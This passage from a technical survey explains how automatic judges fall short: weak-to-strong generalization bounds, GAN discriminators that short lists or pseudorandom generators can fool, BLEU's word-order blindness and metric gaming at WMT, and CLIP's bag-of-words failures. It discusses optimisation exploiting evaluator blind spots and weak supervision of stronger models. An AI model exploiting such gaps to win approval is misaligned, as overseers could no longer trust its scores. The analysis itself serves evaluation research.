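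The same problem affects the paper's result about tools. Under a fifth axiom, a system with T tools has at least T + aT(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where a is the share of pairs of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, the minimum is 55 dimensions for 10 tools and 5,050 for 100. An evaluator limited to five checks per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. But this assumes that every interaction needs its own check. Testing whether the finished program works covers many interactions at once, though it may miss those that don't affect the result.

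When total effort is fixed, only the relative sizes of the distortion indices matter. A scored quality with an index below 1 can therefore get too much effort, contrary to one of the corollaries. In the example above, lowering the evaluator's weight on the first quality to 0.8 reduces its index to 0.9, but the system still puts 76 units of effort into it, more than the ideal 50.

Wang and Huang suggest calculating the evaluator's weights by differentiating the reward model. However, a quality such as factual accuracy is not an input to the model, so someone must first find responses that differ in accuracy and little else. Nadaf's *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, implements the index differently. It takes a list of qualities and a set of tests, and gives a quality a high index if the tests detect it poorly. This version measures whether the tests cover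 a quality, not how heavily a reward model weighs it.

Nadaf also found that reading a reward model's internals can mislead. One method splits the score into contributions from each component of the network, while another swaps a component's activity between a better and a worse response and records how the score changes. The two methods' rankings of components did not agree, with an average rank correlation of −0.256 in one reward model and −0.027 in another.

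### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Ignored qualities can also improve because the generator has already learned more than its supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They trained small models on correct labels, used those models to label new examples, and trained much larger models from the GPT-4 family on the imperfect labels. The larger models almost always became more accurate than their supervisors.

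They measured success by how much of the performance gap the student recovered. If the supervisor is 60% accurate and the larger model would reach 90% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half of the gap. On 22 language benchmarks, students with a very weak supervisor recovered more than 20%, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors and more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. They usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred, which is the job of a reward model.

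"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" argues that a large model has already learned most of what it needs from its original training, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task to perform. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. For the largest gap between supervisor and student, an extra training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

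The students did learn some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap was large, accuracy on the preference task often rose at first and then fell before the student had gone through the data once. Burns and colleagues also note that their models had read a great deal of human writing, which may have made good answers unusually easy to draw out, and that future models may imitate human errors more readily than their students imitated small models. The setting was gentler than reinforcement learning, too. The student learned from labels on a fixed set of examples and had no chance to search for outputs that the supervisor would wrongly approve. (A debate experiment, described in a later section, does have a generator that surpasses its judge.)

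Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a bound for tasks in which models predict a number:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor

The supervisor's error, the student's error and the student's disagreement with the supervisor's labels are all average squared differences. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the student disagrees with those labels by 2 after training, the student's error is at most 3. The disagreement measures the supervisor's mistakes that the student did not learn.

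The proof treats each way of labelling all the inputs as a point. The student can reach only some of these points, and training takes it to the one nearest the supervisor's labels. Suppose the student can also reach the correct labelling, and the reachable set is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points). Then the lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the squared distance from supervisor to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

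The bound therefore assumes squared error, a convex set of possible students, a true answer that the student can represent, and training that finds the exact minimum over the whole distribution. The set is convex when developers train only a network's last linear layer. A second version of the theorem allows for limited data and a student that can only approximate the truth, but its bound has extra error terms.

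Charikar and colleagues found a close match between gain and disagreement, both in simulations and when predicting molecular properties. On one molecular dataset, they trained a strong model on labels from eight different weak ones. The student's error exceeded the simple bound by 0.04 to 0.17 in all eight cases, so the extra terms matter in practice. Still, the supervisor with the lowest bound (0.90) also produced the best student (error 1.07). The result reversed in simulations where the larger network had too little data to learn a good representation. There, more disagreement with the smaller network made the larger one worse, so size alone does not make a student strong.

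### Disagreement without improvement

The most fragile assumption is that the student can represent the truth. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an example where it fails. Let u, z and v be independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1. The supervisor's label is 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z, and its average squared disagreement with the supervisor is 1.

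If the truth is ½u + v, the supervisor's squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so the student is worse. If the truth is −½u − v, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25, so the student is better. The student discarded something that the supervisor had right in the first case and wrong in the second. The inputs, the supervisor's labels, the student and the disagreement are the same in both cases, so we can't tell them apart without true labels, however much other data we have.

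For students that find the closest fit they can represent, Li and Cai show that the gain exactly equals the part of the supervisor's squared error that the student can't represent, minus the error the student would still make with perfect labels. The student copies in full any error it can represent. A student that could represent everything would copy the supervisor exactly, and Burns and colleagues likewise expected perfect imitation with unlimited training data. Most networks can easily represent a preference for long answers, so this kind of filtering would probably offer little protection against it.

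The rule also means that the most accurate of several supervisors is not always the best teacher, because a large error that the student filters out does less harm than a small one that it learns. Some true labels are needed to tell which errors the student will learn. With m supervisors, the number of labels needed to choose between them depends on at most m − 1 unknown directions, however large the student's representation is.

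Other work has relaxed the remaining assumptions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the bound to classification with cross-entropy, the usual error measure for that task. They also replaced the convex set with mixtures of k strong models, which adds an error that vanishes as k grows. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) studies networks with random, fixed features. In some of the regimes it analyses, the student beats the teacher if and only if the part of the target beyond a certain cutoff becomes negligible compared with the teacher's error. This resembles Li and Cai's rule that the student gains only if the error that would remain with perfect labels is smaller than the error it filters out.

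Networks usually change their internal features during training, which most of these theories don't allow. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) analyse a reward model whose features do change. The true reward is a sum of several tasks, and a weak supervisor has learned only one of them. The strong model has already narrowed each task down to a small region of its representation but has not identified the exact feature within it. They prove that training on the weak supervisor's outputs finds the missing feature, and that the number of examples needed depends on the size of the region, not the much larger size of the input.

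For the target task, the proof guarantees only that the student learns about as precisely as the supervisor did. More importantly, it shows that the student keeps what it knew about tasks the supervisor ignores, whereas ordinary training on the target task can erase features that resemble the one being learned. This result requires the other tasks to have more neurons than the target task and little overlap with its region, and nearly all training examples must come from that region. Awano and Suzuki confirmed the result on synthetic data with two-layer networks, which are much simpler than the reward models developers use.

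## What fooling a limited discriminator proves

In the cases so far, the judge stayed fixed while the generator changed, but in a generative adversarial network (GAN), both learn. The generator is a neural network that turns random numbers into outputs, such as pictures of faces. The judge, called the *discriminator*, is a second network trained to give real pictures high scores and generated ones low scores. Developers train the two networks in turns, and the generator has succeeded when the discriminator can do no better than guess which pictures are real.

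Fooling a real discriminator proves less than fooling one that could compute any function, because a real discriminator has a limited number of parameters. The best strategy for an unlimited discriminator is to give each picture x the score P(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)), where P is the distribution of real pictures and Q is the generator's. This strategy beats guessing unless P and Q are the same, so reducing that discriminator to guessing would prove that they are.

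### A distance for each class of discriminators

One network design can compute many scoring functions, one for each setting of its parameters. Together they form a class F. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, measure the distance between two distributions by the largest difference in average score that any member of the class can find:

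d_F(P, Q) = max over f in F of | average of f under P − average of f under Q |

If F contains every function with scores between 0 and 1, this is the total variation distance from the bracket example. If F contains every 1-Lipschitz function (one whose score changes no faster than the output), it is the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If F contains only functions of the bracket totals, the distance between balanced strings and all strings with equal totals is 0.

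Neural networks don't have such an absolute blind spot. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) shows that even a class of single neurons can be enough to distinguish any two different distributions. With ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical, provided that the outputs being judged lie in a bounded region. This is because if every neuron has the same average under P and Q, so does every weighted sum of neurons, and such sums can approximate any continuous function.

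But training never brings the distance to exactly zero. The weights in those sums can be huge, so a difference that is tiny for every neuron may be large for the sum. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a small distance can mean either that two distributions are close or that the class is too weak to separate them.

### How a short list of outputs can pass

Arora and colleagues prove that discriminators with p parameters can't tell a distribution from a uniform choice among roughly p/ε² samples drawn from it, up to a logarithmic factor. Here ε is the largest difference in average score that we are willing to ignore. A generator can therefore fool these discriminators by picking at random from a fixed list of roughly p/ε² randomly drawn real pictures.

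1. Take one discriminator, with scores between 0 and 1. Its average score on the list is probably close to its average over all real pictures, for the same reason that opinion polls work. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the two averages differ by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2mε²).
2. There are infinitely many discriminators, but a small change in the parameters changes the scores only slightly. A fine grid of parameter settings therefore contains a near-copy of every discriminator. With g values for each parameter, the grid has g^p points.
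3. The chance that the list misleads us about at least one discriminator on the grid is at most 2·g^p·exp(−2mε²). This becomes small once m is larger than about p·log(g)/(2ε²).
4. Every other discriminator scores almost the same as its near-copy on the grid, so its two averages are also close.

Suppose a discriminator has 1,000 parameters, each stored in 16 bits. It then has 2^16,000 possible settings, so the grid can include all of them. For ε = 0.1, a list of about 555,000 pictures is enough. A generator could produce only pictures from that list, and no discriminator of this design would find a difference above 0.1.

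Leakage can be zero in this case, since every picture on the list is good. The generator lacks variety, like the generator that repeated one balanced string. The discriminator could even give each of the 555,000 pictures a different score. This is a representation gap, to within ε, between distributions rather than between individual outputs.

Training the discriminator on more real pictures doesn't remove the limit, which comes from the discriminator's number of parameters. Searching for copied training pictures wouldn't reveal the problem either, since the list can consist entirely of new pictures. Arora and colleagues also show that a single network with roughly p² parameters can carry out such a strategy.

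The theorem proves only that a short list can pass, not that training will produce one. The list it allows may also be very long. For a discriminator with 10 million parameters, the same calculation gives 5.5 billion pictures, which most people would consider varied.

### Counting faces with the birthday paradox

A test that compares outputs with one another can quickly reveal that they come from a short list. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. Repeats become likely once a sample is about as large as the square root of the number of possibilities, so a sample of about 900 pictures from the list of 555,000 would probably contain a repeat.

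In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) used this to estimate how many different pictures a GAN can produce. They generated a batch of pictures, had a program select the 20 most similar pairs, and looked through those pairs for duplicates. If about half of batches of size s contain a duplicate, the generator produces roughly s² different pictures.

They trained GANs on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. With DCGAN, a common design at the time, batches of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time, which suggests that it could produce no more than 160,000 different faces. That is fewer than in the training set, yet the duplicates were not copies of training photographs. A design called ALI needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates that often, which suggests about a million different faces. Its discriminator was about the same size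 as DCGAN's, so the variety of faces doesn't depend on discriminator size alone.

Another GAN, trained on small pictures in ten categories, needed batches of only 50 for cars and frogs, and 500 for ships and birds. By the same rule, it could produce about 2,500 different cars, fewer than the 6,000 pictured in the dataset.

These estimates assume that all of a generator's pictures are about equally common. If one picture makes up 10% of the output, a batch of 20 will contain it at least twice 61% of the time, however varied the other pictures are. This is a minor flaw in the test, because a generator that repeats one picture so often also lacks variety. A bigger limitation is that people have to recognise the duplicates, which is hard when the pictures are blurry. The results for bedrooms were inconclusive because the most similar pairs were mostly corrupted pictures with the same noise pattern.

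Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs with discriminators of eight sizes, the largest with about 64 times the capacity of the smallest. The estimated number of different faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size and then levelled off. This fits the theory, but the researchers call the experiment crude, and another explanation, discussed below, is possible.

### Generators that no efficient discriminator can catch

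A generator can probably fool a discriminator much larger than itself without learning the target distribution. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) constructs generators with a fixed number of layers that stay far from the target in Wasserstein distance, yet fool every Lipschitz ReLU network of polynomial size. Polynomial size means that the network grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the output. The Lipschitz condition sets a polynomial limit on how sharply the network's scores can change.

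The construction comes from cryptography, where a *pseudorandom generator* is a fixed procedure that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that efficient tests can't distinguish from a truly random one. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which a generator fools a class of tests with error ε if no test in the class has an advantage above ε. The largest advantage of any test in the class is the discriminator-class distance, with truly random strings as the target.

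The cryptographer Oded Goldreich proposed the best-known candidate for the type that Chen and colleagues need. In the version they tested, the seed has 50 bits and the output has 200. Each output bit depends on five seed bits, chosen at random in advance. It is 1 if the sum of the first three plus the product of the last two is odd, and 0 if it is even.

The procedure has only 2^50 seeds, so it can produce at most one in 2^150 of the possible 200-bit strings. If we write the bits as +1 and −1, any two different strings are at least 2 apart. Almost all of the probability therefore has to move at least that far to match the target, so the Wasserstein distance is at least 2(1 − 2^−150), which is just under 2.

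A judge with unlimited time could detect the difference by listing the output for every seed. A judge given the seed along with the string could rerun the procedure. As with the missing passages about the cost of a second floor, giving the judge more input would help, but making it larger would not.

To prove that networks without the seed fail, Chen and colleagues suppose that one of them succeeds. Some cut-off on its score then gives a yes-or-no test that also succeeds, and a Boolean circuit of polynomial size can compute that test. This contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom generator, which fools every such circuit.

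The result extends to continuous-valued targets. The generator converts groups of pseudorandom bits into binary fractions and feeds them into the network that defines the target. The target only has to be too varied for any set of 2^m points to approximate, where m is the seed length. Another network could reproduce the target perfectly, so the difficulty of generating it doesn't explain this generator's failure.

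#### The assumption behind the result

The theorem assumes that *local* pseudorandom generators exist, which nobody has proved. In these generators, each output bit depends on a fixed number of seed bits, and a seed of m bits produces at least m^c output bits for some constant c above 1.

Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. That weaker assumption is not enough here, because a neural network that imitates an arbitrary circuit may have outputs whose sensitivity to its inputs grows exponentially with depth. The generator would then be more powerful than the discriminators it is supposed to fool.

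The evidence for the local version is fairly good. Several broad families of algorithms provably can't break Goldreich's candidate. *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (2025) describes a known attack on local generators that takes subexponential time, which is too slow to refute the assumption. *Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch* (2026) breaks some generators of Goldreich's type, but its attack requires specially structured connections between seed bits and output bits and does not apply to random ones.

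Chen and colleagues also trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers, on the 50-bit example. None learned to distinguish its output from random strings. This is weaker evidence than the theorem, because standard training may miss a parameter setting that works.

Proving that no discriminator works is also hard. Chen and colleagues show that anyone who proved that an explicit generator fools even shallow networks only slightly larger than its output would also settle long-standing questions about the power of circuits. So a developer whose discriminator finds no difference can't expect a proof that another discriminator would also find none.

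#### Does it matter if no efficient test can tell?

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary GAN training is unlikely to find such a generator. They also suggest that learning the exact distribution may be too strict a goal. If no efficient algorithm can tell the generator's output from real data, the output should be good enough for people and for any program that runs in a reasonable time.

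Some recent theory adopts this weaker goal. *Defensive Generation* (2026) constructs models that a chosen collection of tests can't distinguish from the source of the data, and *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) compares the difficulty of this task with that of ordinary prediction. How much meeting the goal proves depends on which tests are in the collection. The list of 555,000 pictures passes every discriminator of one design but fails a simple search for duplicates.

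### Why a weaker class needs fewer samples

Stronger discriminators miss less, but developers need more real data to use them. Developers can measure average scores only on a sample of that data, and the sample has to be representative for every discriminator in the class at once. By Hoeffding's inequality, 185 outputs are enough to estimate the average score on one test chosen in advance to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. Doing the same for a million tests all at once takes 876 outputs, and for the 2^16,000 discriminators in the earlier example it takes about 555,000.

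A class that contains every 1-Lipschitz function needs far more samples. Arora and colleagues consider a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, scaled so that a typical point lies at distance 1 from the centre. When d is large, nearly all pairs of random points are about 1.4 apart, so the Wasserstein distance between two samples from this distribution is at least 1.1 unless the samples are exponentially large in d. Judged by the distance between samples, a perfect generator would appear to have failed, while one that had memorised the training data would appear perfect even though its true distance from the target distribution is more than 1.

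Livni and Mansour describe the same trade-off for n possible outputs. The class of all functions detects every difference but needs a sample size proportional to n. Tests that each check for a single output need far fewer samples but can miss almost all of the difference. If P is spread evenly over all n outputs and Q over only half of them, the total variation distance is 1/2, but each single-output test shows a difference of only 1/n.

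The trade-off follows from the covering argument. If m samples are enough to estimate every discriminator's average score, a generator that only picks from those m samples will fool every discriminator. Changing the size of the discriminator class can't remove this problem, because the number of samples needed for training and the number the generator needs to fool the class grow together.

### Matching the discriminator to the generator

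Restricting the generator can prevent it from fooling the discriminator with a short list of outputs, since this works only if the generator can produce such a list. In *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, Bai, Ma and Risteski (2019) therefore look for discriminators that need to separate only distributions the generator's design can produce, but can separate any two of them.

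Single-neuron discriminators are enough to tell bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions apart. In 100 dimensions, with equal spread in every direction, the distance they measure is at least about a tenth of the Wasserstein distance, up to a constant factor. In general, this guaranteed fraction is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions.

Neural generators need more elaborate discriminators. The most informative quantity for telling P from Q is log P(x) − log Q(x). If the generator is invertible, so that each output comes from exactly one input, a network only slightly deeper than the generator can compute this quantity by running the generator's steps backwards. Bai and colleagues prove that a small distance under such discriminators guarantees a small Wasserstein distance, and that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the dimension. When the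 distance is small, most of the target's separate clusters must appear in the generator's output, even if there are exponentially many. A weaker guarantee covers generators whose outputs lie on a thin surface in a larger space, as photographs probably do.

These results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues, because a pseudorandom generator is hard to run backwards. Bai and colleagues give this as the reason they need some restriction. A discriminator's size is therefore a poor guide to whether it is strong enough. One slightly deeper than an invertible generator can succeed, while one much larger than a pseudorandom generator fails.

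The guarantees assume that the generator can represent the real distribution and that training reaches a small distance. Bai and colleagues doubt that an invertible network could produce real images. Their experiments used simple synthetic data, including a circle and a spiral, and there the discriminators' distance closely followed the Wasserstein distance.

They also suggest a different reason for the duplicates that Arora and Zhang found. A newly trained discriminator can often tell a GAN's pictures from real ones, so the generator never fooled the whole class of discriminators. The lack of variety would come from incomplete training rather than a blind spot in that class.

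The growth in variety with discriminator size doesn't prove that a blind spot causes the duplicates, because a larger discriminator might also make training work better. A more direct test would be to train new discriminators of the same design to distinguish the finished generator's samples from real data. If they could barely do so while duplicates remained common, the blind spot would be the better explanation.

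### What a restricted discriminator does teach

A discriminator that can't enforce the whole distribution still enforces part of it. Liu and Chaudhuri (2018), in *The Inductive Bias of Restricted f-GANs*, work out which part for discriminators that compute a weighted sum of fixed features, a·φ(x) + b. They assume that a KL-based objective drives the training. If the weights can be as large as necessary, the generator's penalty is

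min KL(P′ ‖ Q), over all distributions P′ with the same average features as the real data

The penalty is zero whenever the generator's average features match those of the data, even if everything else is wrong. Suppose the outputs are numbers and the features are x and x². For both a fair coin flip worth +1 or −1 and the standard bell curve, x averages 0 and x² averages 1, so these discriminators can't tell them apart. Adding x⁴ would reveal the difference, because it averages 1 for the coin and 3 for the bell curve.

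The formula also covers the more realistic case in which the generator can't match the averages. Suppose 70% of real texts are long, and the only feature is whether a text is long. A generator that writes 60% long texts has a penalty of 0.02 nats, and one that writes 90% has a penalty of 0.15, so training favors the first. The chain rule from the bracket example shows that the closest P′ keeps the generator's mixture of good and bad texts within each length, so the quality of the texts doesn't affect the penalty.

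If the weights have a maximum overall size R, the penalty becomes

min over P′ of R · (distance between the average features of P and P′) + KL(P′ ‖ Q)

This combines two much older statistical methods. Maximum likelihood chooses the model with the smallest KL divergence from the data, while the method of moments chooses the one whose average features are closest to the data's. Since P′ can always be Q, the penalty is never more than R times the generator's error in the average features. A discriminator with small weights therefore penalises even a large error only mildly.

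## Scores that lose word order: BLEU and CLIP

BLEU scores machine translations, and CLIP scores how well a caption fits an image. Both are among the best-known automatic judges, but they can give a correct sentence and a scrambled one the same score. BLEU does this because its formula discards most of the word order. CLIP's failure is more surprising because its networks record much of that information, but the final comparison loses it.

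### How BLEU scores a translation

Human evaluation of translations is slow and expensive, so in 2002 researchers at IBM introduced BLEU, which compares a system's translation with one or more human translations, called references. It counts *n-grams*, sequences of n consecutive words, usually for lengths of one to four. For each length, the precision pₙ is the share of n-grams in the system's translation that also occur in a reference. The score is

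BLEU = BP · exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + w₃ log p₃ + w₄ log p₄)

The weights are normally all 1/4, which makes the second factor the geometric mean of the four precisions. BP is the brevity penalty. If the translation has c words and the reference closest to it in length has r, BP is 1 when c is greater than r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. This prevents a system from scoring well by writing only the few words most likely to be correct. For example, a translation half as long as the reference has its score reduced to 37% of what it would be without the penalty.

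Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in Machine Translation Research*, work through a sentence about a man boarding a plane. One system's translation was "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane ..." It has 18 words, counting punctuation marks as words. Fifteen of them match a reference, as do 10 of the 17 pairs of consecutive words, 5 of the 16 triples and 3 of the 15 quadruples. These precisions are 0.83, 0.59, 0.31 and 0.20. One of the references also has 18 words, so there is no brevity penalty and the BLEU score is the geometric mean of the precisions, 0.42.

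### 40,320 arrangements of one sentence

Seven of the 17 word pairs don't match any reference. Cutting the sentence at those seven places gives eight pieces, such as "appeared calm", "when" and "to the American plane". Every matching pair, triple or quadruple lies inside one piece, so we can shuffle the pieces without losing a match. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to order them. In general, a translation with k words and b matching pairs has (k − b)! such arrangements.

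One arrangement begins "which will he was, when taken appeared calm" and has the same BLEU score as the original. A shuffle occasionally raises the score by creating a new match by accident, but no shuffle lowers it.

Long sentences allow far more arrangements. Callison-Burch and colleagues plotted the number for every sentence from one 2005 system and found some with more than 10^73, which requires at least 55 pieces. BLEU also adds up its matches over a whole test set, so the numbers of arrangements for different sentences multiply. Two sentences like the one about the plane allow 1.6 billion combinations.

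Swapping words can also leave the number of matches unchanged. A string that starts "was being led to the calm as he was would take carry him" has as many matching words, pairs, triples and quadruples as the original translation, because it draws its pieces from different references. Words that match no reference can be replaced with other words that don't match, so the system's "when" and "taken" could be "black" and "helicopters".

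This is a representation gap. All arrangements that create no new matches have the same four precisions and length, so no choice of weights can give them different scores.

### When people and BLEU disagreed

Real systems rarely shuffle their words at random, so better evidence comes from the 2005 evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute, which ranked Arabic-to-English translation systems by both human judgment and BLEU. Two judges scored each sentence from 1 to 5 on fluency and, separately, on adequacy, which is how much of the reference's meaning it expressed. The entry that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU.

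One sentence shows how this could happen. In the reference translation, the Iranian minister Kharazi "would boycott" a conference. The entry that people preferred said he "will not attend", which is correct but doesn't match the reference's wording. The system that BLEU ranked second left out the boycott and wrote about "Kharazi's statements to the conference". Its translation had 27 matching words and 20 matching word pairs, while the better translation had 24 and 19. The judges gave it 3 and 2 for adequacy, and gave the better translation 5 and 4. BLEU failed here because it gives no credit for a paraphrase, which is a different weakness from its insensitivity to word order.

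Across the seven entries that Callison-Burch and colleagues plotted, BLEU scores accounted for only 14% of the variation in adequacy (R² = 0.14) and almost none of the variation in fluency (R² = 0.002). Without the entry that people ranked first, R² rose to 0.87 for adequacy and 0.742 for fluency.

That entry was only partly automatic. English speakers who knew no Arabic had chosen between alternative translations of each phrase and edited the result. The other six were fully automatic statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same texts, and BLEU ranked them well. Six points are few for a correlation, but the pattern makes sense because when systems make similar errors, the number of matches is a reasonable guide to how many errors they make.

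Most of those six systems had been tuned to raise their BLEU scores, and BLEU still ranked them well. The tuning adjusted only the weights of a few components, and such systems usually included one that favoured ordinary English word order, so the systems probably had little chance to produce the scrambled sentences that BLEU would have accepted.

To check that human editing wasn't the whole explanation, Callison-Burch and colleagues compared Systran, a translation program built on hand-written rules, with two statistical systems. They trained one of these on so little data that its BLEU score was only slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that Systran's BLEU score greatly understated the quality of its translations.

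The problem shrinks only as a translation comes closer to the wording of a reference. If 14 of the 17 pairs in the 18-word sentence had matched, only 4! = 24 arrangements would have remained, and a perfect match leaves just one. Callison-Burch and colleagues note that the problem shrinks as translations improve, but an excellent paraphrase can still break into many pieces.

They still considered BLEU suitable for tracking changes to a single system, comparing systems of the same type and tuning, until a better metric arrived. They advised against using it to compare very different systems or to detect improvements in qualities it measures badly. They also suggested that researchers revisit earlier work on grammar and word meaning that had failed to raise BLEU scores.

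### What has replaced BLEU

BLEU's successors use neural networks. BERTScore matches words by similarity of meaning instead of spelling. COMET is trained to predict the scores that people give translations. The 2022 report on the metrics competition at WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, had "Stop using BLEU" in its title. More recently, developers have asked a large language model to score the translation.

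*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared dozens of automatic judges with human ratings. Its main measure is roughly how often a judge agrees with people about which of two translation systems is better, with more weight on clear differences. GPT-4.1 scored 0.849, BLEU 0.770 and the 2022 version of COMET 0.709. A network that received only the original text, not the translation, scored 0.509.

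COMET seems to have done poorly partly because some developers train their translation systems to score well on it or similar metrics. When Lavie and colleagues removed the systems that might have been trained this way, COMET's agreement with people rose to 0.770, while BLEU's hardly changed, at 0.769, and GPT-4.1's fell slightly to 0.840. They advise developers not to evaluate a system with a metric that was used in any way to train it.

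Tuning on COMET may not be the whole explanation. A network that scores a translation without the original text or a reference improved even more, from 0.572 to 0.684, although it is not an obvious target for tuning. The tuned systems may have learned surface features that several such networks score highly.

Language models did less well when the task was to compare translations of a single passage. GPT-4.1 scored 0.489, below both BLEU (0.543) and the network that received only the translation (0.494). Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain this, but they note that the passages were longer and harder than in earlier years, and that there were fewer of them.

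BLEU also depends on good references. Its agreement with human judgments was 0.151 lower for languages with poor references than for languages with excellent ones, while GPT-4.1's was only 0.030 lower. Some systems also made a new kind of mistake by writing in the wrong language or alphabet, such as Serbian in Latin letters instead of Cyrillic. A second human annotator identified the worst Serbian translations with an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4.1, 0.42 for COMET and 0.18 for BLEU.

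By 2026 language models led on single passages too. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a technical report from Tencent, reproduces results from that year's WMT competition. In comparisons of whole systems, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.924 and a variant of BLEU scored 0.885. On single passages they scored 0.736 and 0.566. The organisers had changed the measure for single passages, so better models may not fully explain the reversal since 2025.

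Developers have started using language models as judges instead. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the company Cohere, uses GPT-5.6 Sol to score adequacy and fluency without references, on the grounds that two leading trained metrics no longer correlate well with human evaluation. These judges could also become less reliable if developers use them to optimise their systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that developers may already have done so, and WMT let its human evaluation override its automatic ranking.

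The human ratings are themselves noisy. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that, on some tasks, language models agreed with human annotators as well as the annotators agreed with one another, but both kinds of agreement were low. In a test described in *Hy-MT3*, ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100, and the standard deviation of their scores for each translation averaged almost 16 points.

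### How CLIP compares an image and a caption

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length, usually 512 or 768 numbers. We can treat each list as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. CLIP measures how well the image and caption match by the *cosine similarity* of their arrows. To calculate it, we multiply each number in one list by the corresponding number in the other, add up the products and divide by the lengths of both arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

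CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. Training raised the similarity of each image to its own caption and lowered its similarity to the other captions in the same batch. CLIPScore, a popular metric for captions, multiplies the cosine similarity between CLIP's image and caption embeddings by 2.5 and replaces negative values with zero. It therefore ranks captions in the same order as CLIP, except that captions with negative similarity tie at zero.

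### Swapped and shuffled captions

An image of an orange square and a blue triangle should match "an orange square and a blue triangle" better than "a blue square and an orange triangle". Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested whether CLIP makes this distinction on three sets of computer-generated scenes, one with simple shapes and two with animals. CLIP chose the right caption 58%, 53% and 50% of the time; guessing would give 50%. A bag-of-words model, which registers only which words occur, would do about as well.

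CLIP sometimes scores the wrong description higher than the right one. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) placed pictures of two fruits or vegetables side by side and had CLIP choose the colour of one of them from five options. With a single object, it was almost always right. With two, it did worse than chance, and about 80% of the time it chose the colour of the other object, such as purple for a lemon beside an aubergine.

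The likely reason is that "lemon" already implies yellow, so adding "purple" makes the caption match the aubergine as well. When Yamada and colleagues used objects in unnatural colours, such as a red lemon, CLIP chose between the two colours in the image almost at random.

CLIP's failure is less extreme on shuffled captions. In one test, it had to pick the original caption of an everyday photograph from five versions, and it succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. But shuffled captions are bad English, so a model can reject them without using the image, whereas both captions in the tests with swapped colours are equally good English.

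Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, measured how changes in the wording of 190 queries affected searches through about a million video frames, using several versions of CLIP. Cutting a query down to keywords changed the results more than shuffling those keywords afterwards. Even adding a full stop to the end of a query was enough to change which frames came first. CLIP is therefore not literally a bag-of-words model, since its results can change with details that don't affect a query's meaning and change little with some that do.

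Winoground, a harder test, pairs two images with two captions that contain the same words in different orders. Tran and Rossetto report that models like CLIP do only slightly better than chance on it. But Yamada and colleagues note that some of its examples also require common sense or the ability to find small objects, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model ignored word order.

### The information is there, but the comparison loses it

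CLIP might fail on swapped captions because its networks never record which colour belongs to which object, or because they record it in a form that the cosine doesn't use. To find out which, Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes, which compute weighted sums of CLIP's numbers. A probe for cubes, for example, was trained to predict the cube's colour from either the image numbers or the caption numbers alone. The test included only combinations of colour and object that were absent from the probes' training data.

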